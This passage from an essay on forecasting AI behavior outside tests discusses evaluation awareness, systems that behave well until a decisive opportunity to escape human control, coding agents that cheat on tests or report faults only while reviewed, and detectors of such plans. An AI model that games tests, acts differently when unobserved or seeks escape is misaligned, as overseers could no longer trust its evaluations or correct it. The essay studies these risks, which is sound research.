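An AI system might behave differently because an evaluator is examining it, if it can tell, whereas an emerald doesn't change color because a jeweler is examining it. GPT-5.2's success at recognizing OpenAI's ordinary tests means that an evaluator can no longer dismiss B by claiming that no system can tell tests from real use. It doesn't show that GPT-5.2 behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it.

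If a chemical reaction behaves the same way in 20 laboratories, a chemist can reasonably expect the same result in a factory, because the reaction doesn't depend on being in a laboratory. But an AI system could behave the same way in 20 quite different tests because they are all tests, and then behave differently outside them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a further problem, which he calls "generalization without room for mistakes", in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. It concerns "dangerous inputs", his term for situations where a system has a real chance of escaping human control. A developer who puts a system in such a situation is relying on it to reject the chance. She can't check beforehand that it will, because a realistic enough check would expose people to the same risk. If the system escapes control completely, she can't correct the mistake and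 try again.

He doesn't think the problem is hopeless in itself. Engineers landed people on the moon without being able to practice the whole mission first. A developer also needs good behavior only in the dangerous situations the system will actually face, not in every conceivable one. But he worries that several other difficulties make the problem worse for advanced AI. Evaluators may misjudge complicated behavior even in safe tests, and a system may actively work against them. Some situations would be safe to test but can't be created yet, such as a world with technology that doesn't exist, and some tasks take so many months that nobody can run enough of them.

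The range of safe tests also shrinks as systems become more capable. A system that is very good at manipulation may be dangerous to talk to at length, and one that is very good at hacking may be dangerous to run on an ordinary computer. A developer could therefore have the fewest safe tests for the systems she most needs to know about. After a system behaves well in its first dangerous situation, she faces the same problem with the next kind of dangerous situation, although the first success gives her some evidence that her methods work.

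Carlsmith's problem makes the example with A and B less reassuring. Ten harmless uses after release made B very unlikely only because B predicted harm half the time. Suppose instead that, under B, the system would behave harmlessly until it had one decisive opportunity. A million harmless ordinary uses would then be equally probable under both hypotheses, as the test results were, so the evaluators' probabilities for B would still be 0.1 and 0.001 when the opportunity came.

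### Forecasting each regime separately

A predictivist can accept all this and still deny that forecasting is the problem. She might say she made a mistake only if she used a forecast of behavior in tests as a forecast of behavior after release. She should give a separate forecast for each setting and state how she thinks the settings are related.

Dawid treats questions about causes in this way. In his view, "causality does not exist" in the physical world, just as de Finetti thought that probability doesn't. A causal theory is an ambitious kind of probabilistic theory, which claims that some relationship stays the same across regimes. He considers patients with headaches under three regimes. In one, a doctor makes them take aspirin, in another she withholds it, and in the third they decide for themselves. A simple causal theory is that, once a forecaster knows whether a patient took aspirin,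 the regime makes no further difference to how long the headache will last:

p(duration | took aspirin, own choice) = p(duration | took aspirin, doctor's order)

p(duration | no aspirin, own choice) = p(duration | no aspirin, doctor's order)

Both sides of each equation are observable frequencies, so researchers can test the theory by comparing them. If people with bad headaches are more likely to choose aspirin, the equations will not hold. Researchers can then check whether the forecasts agree across regimes after accounting for another variable, such as headache severity. If the forecasts agree, researchers can use data from one regime to make forecasts for another.

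An AI evaluator could do something similar. Suppose a coding agent cheats in 1.9 percent of test sessions and 9.1 percent of real ones. The evaluator divides the sessions by whether the agent's written reasoning mentions a test. In both regimes, the agent cheats in 1 percent of the sessions where it mentions one and 10 percent of the sessions where it doesn't. The overall rates differ only because it mentions a test in 90 percent of test sessions and 10 percent of real ones. She can now forecast cheating in a third regime by estimating only how often the agent will mention a test there, without making any claim about what the agent wants.

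This is the predictivist's best reply, because it turns a vague worry about new situations into a relationship that people can check. However, the evaluator found the relationship by comparing two regimes she had already observed. She can't check it in a regime with no data, such as the agent's first week in charge of a company's servers, so she has to assume it still holds there. Dawid acknowledges that researchers may face severe practical obstacles to gathering data in some regimes, but adds that it is at least clear in principle what they would have to do. To gather data on Carlsmith's dangerous situations, they would have to put the AI in those situations, which is what they are trying to avoid.

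If the evaluator assumes nothing about how the tested and untested situations are related, her forecast for the untested ones is the same one she would have made before testing began.

### Giving a range instead of one number

The evaluator could also admit she doesn't know which prior to use. If she considers any probability for B between 0.001 and 0.1 reasonable, she can report that the chance of harm on the first use is between 0.15 and 5.1 percent. The range is more informative to a developer than either number alone, because it shows how much the answer depends on a prior that the tests didn't affect.

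Whether a range is enough depends on the stakes. Suppose harm would mean a loss of 1,000 units and release is otherwise worth 10. The developer should then release the system if the chance of harm is below 1 percent. The range includes forecasts above and below that threshold, so she still has to decide whether B's probability is above or below about 0.018. But if harm would mean a loss of 10,000 units, even the lowest forecast implies an expected loss of 15, and she should hold the system back whichever prior she prefers. When the possible harm is catastrophic, a range will often be enough to decide, usually in favor of caution. A developer who always chose caution would risk Fudenberg and Levine's second mistake, because she would never collect the data that could show she was too cautious.

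Ranges are also harder to grade than single forecasts. If an evaluator says the chance of harm is between zero and 100 percent, no outcome can prove her wrong. De Finetti's single betting price avoided this problem. An evaluator who gives a range is in effect quoting one price for buying and a higher price for selling, and she may refuse to bet at any price in between. Bellot and colleagues' bounds are easier to grade because they follow from stated assumptions and data. If the agent chooses a decision that the bounds rule out, an observer will know that one of the assumptions was false.

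### Widening the tests

The most practical response is to test the untested situations. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer gets tighter bounds by watching an agent in several environments, each with different variables under experimental control. In the medical example, she could give the second drug to some patients in a trial and see how each treatment affects them. If the system also learned from the trial, it would hold correct beliefs about those patients, and she could predict its choice.

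Carlsmith also expects wide testing to help a great deal. Psychologists can run only a few slow, expensive experiments on people, within ethical limits, while AI researchers can quickly run a system on an enormous variety of safe inputs. When they find worrying behavior, they can change one detail at a time until they know what triggers it, and they can repeat the tests after each change in training. He thinks AI systems may soon undergo far more extensive behavioral tests than even the people in positions where trust matters most.

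Wide testing also gives stronger evidence against B than the original example suggests, because that example assumed that the system recognizes every test. Suppose it mistakes one test in 100 for real use, and acts harmfully in half of those cases. Its probability of harm on each test rises from 0.001 to about 0.006. Under this version of B, 1,000 harmless tests in a row have a probability of only about 0.0025, compared with 0.37 under A. Observing them would lower the first evaluator's probability for B from 0.1 to about 0.0007, and her forecast of harm on the first use from 5.1 percent to about 0.14 percent. Evaluators therefore need to fool a system only occasionally, in situations where it would do harm if it thought nobody was testing it.

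This works less well against a system that waits for a decisive opportunity. Such a system could behave harmlessly whenever it had any doubt, so evaluators would have to stage the opportunity convincingly without giving the system real power. That may be possible for a chance to cheat on a coding task, but it is much harder for a chance to take over a company's computers, because a capable system could look for signs that the computers were real.

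Carlsmith therefore treats deliberate deception as a separate problem. He thinks that if researchers could establish that a system follows instructions in safe situations and isn't faking good behavior, forecasting its behavior in dangerous ones would become much easier. A new situation could still change how the system behaves, but the system would not be trying to hide this. Researchers could then study how its behavior changes from one safe situation to another, and they would have a reason to expect similar changes in a dangerous one.

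People do make confident forecasts about situations that nobody has tested. Carlsmith says he can be quite confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, even if Bob has never had the chance. His confidence has to come from a belief that connects that situation with ones in which he has seen Bob and other people act. An evaluator needs a similar belief about an AI system to forecast its behavior beyond her tests, whether or not that belief is about goals, and she has much less experience to base it on.

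## Do hypotheses about goals improve forecasts in new situations?

Carlsmith's confidence in his friend Bob probably depends on what he thinks Bob cares about. People often forecast what someone will do in new circumstances by assuming that her goals will stay the same and working out what they would lead her to do. If AI systems also have goals that stay the same across situations, an evaluator who identified them could forecast behavior in situations she can't test.

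### Lucas's argument and Marschak's reply

The Lucas critique, from 1976, is the best-known argument for forecasting behavior from goals. Equations fitted to behavior under an old policy can fail under a new one because people adapt. Lucas assumed that people's preferences stay the same, so he wanted economists to estimate those preferences and derive the new behavior from them.

One of his examples was consumer spending. Suppose a household plans ten years ahead and wants to spend the same amount every year. When it gets a one-time bonus of $1,000, it spends an extra $100 in each of the ten years (ignoring interest). An economist who has seen many such bonuses estimates that households spend ten cents of each extra dollar in the year they receive it. The government then cuts the household's taxes by $1,000 a year for all ten years. Using that estimate, the economist predicts $100 of extra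 spending in the first year, but the household spends the full $1,000. Someone who knew that the household wanted steady spending would have forecast both cases correctly.

Similarly, suppose a coding agent has reported every faulty test while reviewers were reading its work, and the developer plans to stop the reviews. An evaluator who forecasts from this record alone will expect the reports to continue. But if the agent's goal is to get high marks from reviewers, rather than to produce working software, it will have no reason to report faulty tests once the reviews end.

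Lucas's argument works only if the forecaster has identified the right preferences and knows how the people affected understand the new policy. For example, a household that expects the tax cut to last one year will spend only $100 of it. An evaluator who knows an AI system's goal but not its beliefs has the same difficulty, as Bellot and colleagues' bounds show.

The economist Jacob Marschak had already suggested a limit to this argument in 1953. He agreed that when a policy changes, a forecaster may need to know about things like preferences and costs, but he thought she needs to know only as much about them as bears on her question.

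In an example like one of his, a monopolist can sell *q* units at a price of 100 − *q* dollars. Each unit costs $20 to make, and the firm pays a tax of *t* dollars on it. The firm earns the most when it sells:

q = (100 − 20 − t) / 2

An official who knows none of this has seen the firm sell 40 units with no tax and 35 with a tax of $10. She draws a straight line through the two points and forecasts sales of 25 units at a tax of $30, which is correct. The same line would fit a firm with a price of 120 − *q* and a cost of $40, but she doesn't need to know which firm she is dealing with.

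If the government instead capped the price at $50, the first firm would sell 50 units and the second would sell 70. The official would then need to tell the firms apart, and she couldn't do that from her record of taxes and sales. Similarly, an evaluator may be able to forecast how often an agent will cheat on longer tasks by extending a trend. To forecast what the agent will do after the reviews end, she needs to know whether its behavior depends on being reviewed, but she doesn't need a full account of what it wants.

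### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett thought that ascribing a goal to something is a way of predicting what it will do. He described three stances a person can take to make such predictions. In the physical stance, she works from the object's parts and the laws of physics. In the design stance, she assumes that it will do what its makers built it for, as people do when they trust an alarm clock without knowing how it works. In the intentional stance, she treats it as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want in its position, and expects it to do whatever serves those goals given those beliefs. People do this when they play chess against a computer and prepare for its best move.

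In Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and goals if treating it as though it had them (the intentional stance) reliably predicts its behavior, and simpler methods don't predict it as well. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is, for example, doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict already. If Dennett is right, an evaluator can score a goal hypothesis like any other forecasting method, so she doesn't have to choose between inferring goals and forecasting behavior.

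Realists about the mind, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, hold that beliefs and goals are internal states that cause behavior. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold any conversation of a certain length by looking up its replies in an enormous table. Block concluded that the machine would not be intelligent, even if its replies were sensible. A realist can add that it would have no goals, even if people could predict its replies by pretending that it did.

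A realist thinks there is a fact about what a system's goal is, just as there is a fact about the proportion of red balls in de Finetti's fixed urn, and that researchers might discover it by looking inside. Someone who agrees with Dennett can also learn from looking inside, because a system's internal workings affect what it would do in situations nobody has observed. The two views differ about what a goal is, but both imply that a good hypothesis about a system's goal should help people forecast its behavior. In 2026, researchers tested several hypotheses about beliefs and preferences, with mixed results.

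### Beliefs that carry over to new decisions

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single number, interpreted as a model's degree of belief, can predict its answers to many different prompts about the same case. Each case had an unknown with two possible values: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, or which of two groups in a social science experiment had the higher average result. They tested nine language models on 500 cases of each kind, with 16 prompts per case. Three prompts asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision.

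Most of the decisions came in three equivalent versions. For example, one prompt told the model to act if the probability was above 20 percent. Another offered a bet that gained four points if the event happened and lost one point if it did not, which breaks even at 20 percent. A third told the model that missing a real case was four times as bad as a false alarm, which also makes 20 percent the threshold for acting.

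To forecast decisions across all these versions, Smolin and Wilder used one formula:

log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of z − log-odds of τ)

The log-odds of a probability *p* is log[p/(1 − p)]. The model's inferred belief is *z*, and τ is the break-even probability that follows from the prompt. β measures how sharply the decision depends on the gap between their log-odds, and α allows for a general tendency to act or not to act. Suppose α is 0, β is 3 and the model's belief is 25 percent. The model will then act about 70 percent of the time when the break-even probability is 20 percent, and about 23 percent of the time when it is 33 percent.

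The researchers fitted their equations to some of the cases and then tested them on others. In each new case, they inferred the belief from the model's probability judgments and forecast its decisions, or did the reverse. For the most capable models, the forecasts had a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95, meaning that they ranked two cases in the right order in 80 to 95% of comparisons. Guessing would score 0.5. Forecasts for weaker models were much less accurate.

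In these tests, the researchers had already seen each kind of prompt. They then left out one of the three versions of the decisions, one of the three subjects, or both, and forecast the omitted cases. For the most capable models, the forecasts still ranked cases almost perfectly and explained roughly 60 to 80 percent of the variation in decisions. This is good evidence that an inferred belief can help a forecaster with prompts other than those she inferred it from.

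The new situations were quite similar to the old ones. Each required a single decision about a yes-or-no question, and no model had to carry out a plan over many steps. The prompts in the transfer tests also told the model how to weigh the possible results, so the researchers supplied the goal and inferred only a belief. They found that the belief and the goal together predicted the model's decision.

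A belief may also be specific to one conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about the same case several times before giving a probability. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning the model followed. Answers from one conversation helped predict decisions in another, but they usually helped more within the same conversation. A goal that an evaluator infers from a few conversations could likewise be specific to those conversations.

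### Preferences that don't motivate

Preferences have predicted new behavior less well. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from one country or another. For each model, they fitted a utility to each outcome, so that a larger difference in utility made the model more likely to choose the outcome with the higher utility. These utilities predicted 94.4 percent of the pairwise choices that the researchers had left out of the fitting.

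Zhou and Ackerman then checked whether the models would work harder for the outcomes they preferred. They asked each model to enter a competition by writing essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. If its entry won, a sponsor would supposedly fund a certain outcome. The model did each task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models then compared the entries without seeing what the sponsor had promised. The researchers also tested other changes to the prompt in the same way.

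| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the judges preferred the entry from the first prompt | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers an outcome the model prefers | Offers an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urges the model to do its best | Does not urge it | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Offers a harmful outcome | Offers no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

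The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference for any model on any task. The models could have written better, since they did when the prompt urged them to. Larger differences in utility didn't help either, and the models wrote no better to save 1,000 lives than when nothing was at stake. An evaluator who used the fitted utilities to forecast effort would have wrongly predicted better writing for the preferred outcomes.

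Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences found this way don't act as incentives, so an alarming preference is not necessarily a safety concern. Another possible explanation is that the models preferred some outcomes but didn't believe a sponsor would really fund them. The harmful outcomes made the writing worse, so the models didn't ignore the promises completely, but they may have reacted to the harmful words without believing in the sponsor. The researchers also did not test the most advanced models. Still, the result shows that a preference can predict one kind of choice very well and fail to predict another kind of behavior.

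In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) found a similar gap in games. They gave three language models 15 sets of questions about sharing money and protecting the environment. The models also played three games in which a player's own earnings can conflict with a partner's earnings or with the environment.

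In one game, each player receives ten tokens and decides how many to contribute. Suppose that each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner. Contributing a token then costs the player 0.6 and gives the partner 0.8. If θ is the weight the player puts on the partner's earnings, the value of contributing one token is:

(1 − θ) × (−0.6) + θ × 0.8

The models' answers to the questions implied that θ was about one half. The value is then 0.1, so the models should contribute everything. But in the games they played as if θ were close to zero, which makes the value −0.6, so they should contribute nothing. In the final round of each game, the models earned more for themselves than Abels and colleagues would have predicted from the answers. Poor planning can't explain the difference, because no later rounds remained to plan for.

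Preferences inferred from one game were more useful for forecasting another. The researchers told the models to adopt priorities such as caring only about the environment. They estimated each model's preferences from one game, along with habits such as repeating its last move, and used both to forecast its choices in another. In most cases, these forecasts were right at least as often as forecasts that assumed the model would pursue its assigned priorities perfectly.

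This supports the idea that something stable carries over between similar situations, but preferences may be only part of it. A small contribution could mean that a player doesn't care about its partner or that it ignores later rounds, and Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't always tell such explanations apart. The rival forecasts in the transfer tests also used preferences, so those tests don't show how accurate forecasts would have been without them.

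### Asking a model for its reasons

An evaluator could also ask a system why it acted as it did. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models from four families choose between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. They estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute. For example, if safety has a weight of 1 and drug A is two levels safer than drug B, safety adds 2 to the case for A.

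These weights predicted 80.4 percent of choices on new problems. The attribute that the models named as most important matched the one with the largest estimated effect in only 61.0 percent of cases. Mismatches occurred about 11 percent of the time when one attribute clearly had the largest effect, compared with 42 percent when the top two were nearly equal.

Freedman and Toni tested 314 cases in which the attribute they had inferred from the model's behavior differed from the one the model named. Removing the inferred attribute from the prompt changed the model's choice 59.2 percent of the time, compared with 36.0 percent for the named attribute. An evaluator forecasting the effect of removing an attribute would therefore have done better to use the model's past choices than its explanation.

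Explanations can still improve forecasts, as Hong and Roth found in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). They showed people and language models another model's answer to a yes-or-no question, then asked them to predict that model's answer to a changed version of the question. For example, the first question might ask whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second might ask about a sports car. Seeing the model's explanation raised accuracy by an average of about 30 percentage points for a weaker language-model judge and about 15 for a stronger one. It also improved people's predictions.

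The stronger judge gained less because it could already predict many of the answers. Explanations written after the answer helped about as much as reasoning written before it. Hong and Roth did not assume that the explanations accurately described what caused the answers. If a model writes that cheetahs can run at 70 miles an hour, a reader learns something about how it will answer other questions about cheetahs, even if the model reached its first answer some other way. But a follow-up question about a faster car differs little from the original, and a model with a motive to hide would have a reason to give a misleading explanation.

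### A character as the latent variable

None of these experiments tested whether a goal hypothesis can forecast rare and dangerous behavior. Some alignment researchers want to study motives directly to forecast it, because ordinary behavior is consistent with many objectives. They worry that training could improve a system's test results without changing its motives, leaving the rare cases as dangerous as before.

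These researchers would start by finding out which of a system's motives override others. A developer might specify in writing that a system should put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful, but training might produce a different order. Researchers could try to reconstruct the actual order from the system's behavior, explanations and internal activity. Even a partial answer would help if it predicted when the system would stop being helpful in order to avoid harm. These researchers acknowledge that ordinary words such as "drive" and "value" may not describe what they find, and that some misbehavior has no motive behind it, as when a string of nonsense characters makes a model break its rules.

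Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, propose a more specific hypothesis in *The Persona Selection Model*. A language model first learns to imitate many characters, because it has to predict text by and about real and fictional people. Further training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which is the one users talk to. In this account, the latent variable that explains an AI system's behavior is a character with traits, beliefs and goals, so a person who understands the character can forecast what it will do in an unfamiliar situation, much as a reader can guess what a character in a novel will do next.

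The best evidence for this model comes from surprising effects of training. In one experiment, researchers trained a language model to write insecure code, and it began to express a desire to harm people in conversations that had nothing to do with code. An evaluator forecasting from its earlier conversations would not have expected this. Marks and colleagues argue that the training makes the Assistant more malicious in general because a malicious person would be more likely than a competent and honest one to write insecure code for someone who hadn't asked for it.

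The explanation resembles Bayes' rule. Suppose the language model starts with a probability of 0.02 that the Assistant is malicious and 0.98 that it is helpful. A malicious character would write insecure code without being asked half the time, and a helpful one would do so 1 percent of the time. After one example of such code, the probability that the Assistant is malicious is:

(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.51

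Now suppose the user in the example explicitly asks for insecure code, and either character would write it 90 percent of the time. The probability stays at 0.02. Researchers have found a similar effect in real training. When they changed the prompts to request insecure code, the examples no longer made the model broadly malicious. (The numbers here are only an illustration, since training a language model does not follow Bayes' rule exactly.)

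Marks and colleagues use their model to explain results that researchers already had, so these explanations aren't a record of successful forecasts in Dawid's sense. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of an AI system's behavior the Assistant's character explains. The language model may work like a simulator with no aims of its own, or it may have aims and play the Assistant only because this serves them. In the second case, an evaluator could understand the Assistant perfectly and still be wrong about what the system would do.

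### Can a goal hypothesis do more than repeat its prior?

A critic could object that fitting a goal hypothesis to test results adds no information about untested situations. A system that behaves harmlessly in every test might be harmless everywhere or only during tests, so an evaluator's forecast of its behavior after release still depends on how likely she thought each possibility was before testing. Thinking of the system as a character doesn't solve this problem, because some fictional characters also behave well only when someone is watching.

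The objection holds for evidence from tests that the system always recognizes. But a prior doesn't have to be arbitrary. If Marks and colleagues are right, an evaluator can base her prior on how characters with certain traits usually behave, and revise it as she learns how earlier systems acted after release. She can also look inside the system, or change something about its situation, to collect evidence that is more likely under A than under B, or the reverse.

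Suppose researchers have a detector that looks for signs inside a system that it plans to act differently when nobody is testing it. They have tried it on systems they deliberately trained to behave like A or B. It gave a warning for 80 percent of the B systems and 10 percent of the A systems. An evaluator who starts with a probability of 0.1 for B runs it on a new system and gets a warning. Her new probability for B is:

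(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.47

If the chance of harm on the first use is 0.5 under B and 0.001 under A, the detector's warning raises her forecast of harm from about 5 percent to about 24 percent. If the detector had given no warning, her forecast would have fallen to about 1.3 percent.

She still assumes that the detector works as well on the new system as on those researchers trained to have known motives. Marks and colleagues give a reason for some optimism. Language models seem to represent the Assistant's traits in the same way as the traits of characters in ordinary text. In one study they describe, researchers found a pattern of activity in OpenAI's GPT-4o that was stronger in versions that narrow training had made broadly malicious. The same pattern appeared when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters, and strengthening or weakening it made the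 malicious behavior more or less common. But Marks and colleagues warn that researchers may be finding mainly the patterns that are easiest to interpret.

Experiments that change one thing at a time can also separate hypotheses that fit the same record. Freedman and Toni, for example, removed one attribute at a time from their prompts. To separate A from B, researchers could try to suppress the system's internal representation of the belief that it is being tested. If B is true, the system should then cause harm about half the time, so ten harmless results in a row would be as strong evidence against B as ten harmless uses after release.

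This is true only if the researchers hide the test successfully every time. If they succeed only one time in ten, ten harmless results would lower the evaluator's probability for B only from 0.1 to about 0.06. Suppressing part of a system's internal activity could also damage the system in other ways, so that it no longer behaves as it normally would.

A predictivist can use all of this evidence in her forecasts without believing that goals exist, because detector readings and experimental results are observable. But she would have had little reason to suppress the system's belief that it was being tested if she hadn't considered a hypothesis like B. A goal hypothesis can therefore improve forecasts by helping forecasters choose which observations to make, even when it predicts poorly.

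### Forecasting the effects of retraining

A developer who learns that her system cheats will usually want to correct it, so she needs to forecast how it will behave after a change she has not yet made. Suppose a coding agent cheats on 5 percent of faulty tests. It may not understand that editing a test counts as cheating, or it may be trying to get high marks from its reviewers. The developer plans to retrain it with a penalty for every case of cheating that reviewers catch.

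If the agent misunderstood the rule, the retraining might reduce cheating to 0.5 percent everywhere. If it wants high marks, cheating might fall to 0.5 percent in reviewed work but stay at 5 percent elsewhere. A developer who finds the two explanations equally likely would forecast cheating in 2.75 percent of the faulty tests that nobody reviews. Her record of past cheating can't improve this forecast if both explanations fit it equally well. She could first test the explanations by stating the rule clearly in the prompt. This should reduce the cheating if the cause was a misunderstanding, but an agent that wanted high marks would have no reason to stop when it expected no review.

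Lucas's argument is less helpful here because retraining can change an AI system's goals, so the developer needs to know how training affects goals as well as how goals affect behavior. The persona selection model is an attempt to explain this. In one set of training examples, the user asks for insecure code, and in the other, the user doesn't. Someone who looked only at the code would expect both sets to have the same effect. Marks and colleagues compare the difference between them to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

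Marks and colleagues also apply the idea to a training decision. Suppose a developer wants a system to keep its instructions confidential. She could train it to claim that it has none, or to reply that it can't share them. Both answers protect the instructions, but the first is a lie. They predict that training on the first answer would make the Assistant more willing to lie. A developer could check this by training one copy of the system on each answer and counting how often each copy lies about other subjects.

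Marschak's reply applies to retraining too. If a developer has retrained 50 similar systems in the same way and recorded how their behavior changed, she may be able to forecast the effect on the next one without knowing why the method works. She needs a causal explanation when the method is new, or when it might change behavior her records don't cover, such as what a system does when nobody is watching.

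The cause of a model's behavior may not be a goal. Marks and colleagues think that when a string of nonsense characters makes a model break its rules, the string exploits a fault in the underlying language model without changing the Assistant's character. If so, a developer who tried to give the Assistant better values would be correcting the wrong thing. She might do better to block such strings before they reach the model.
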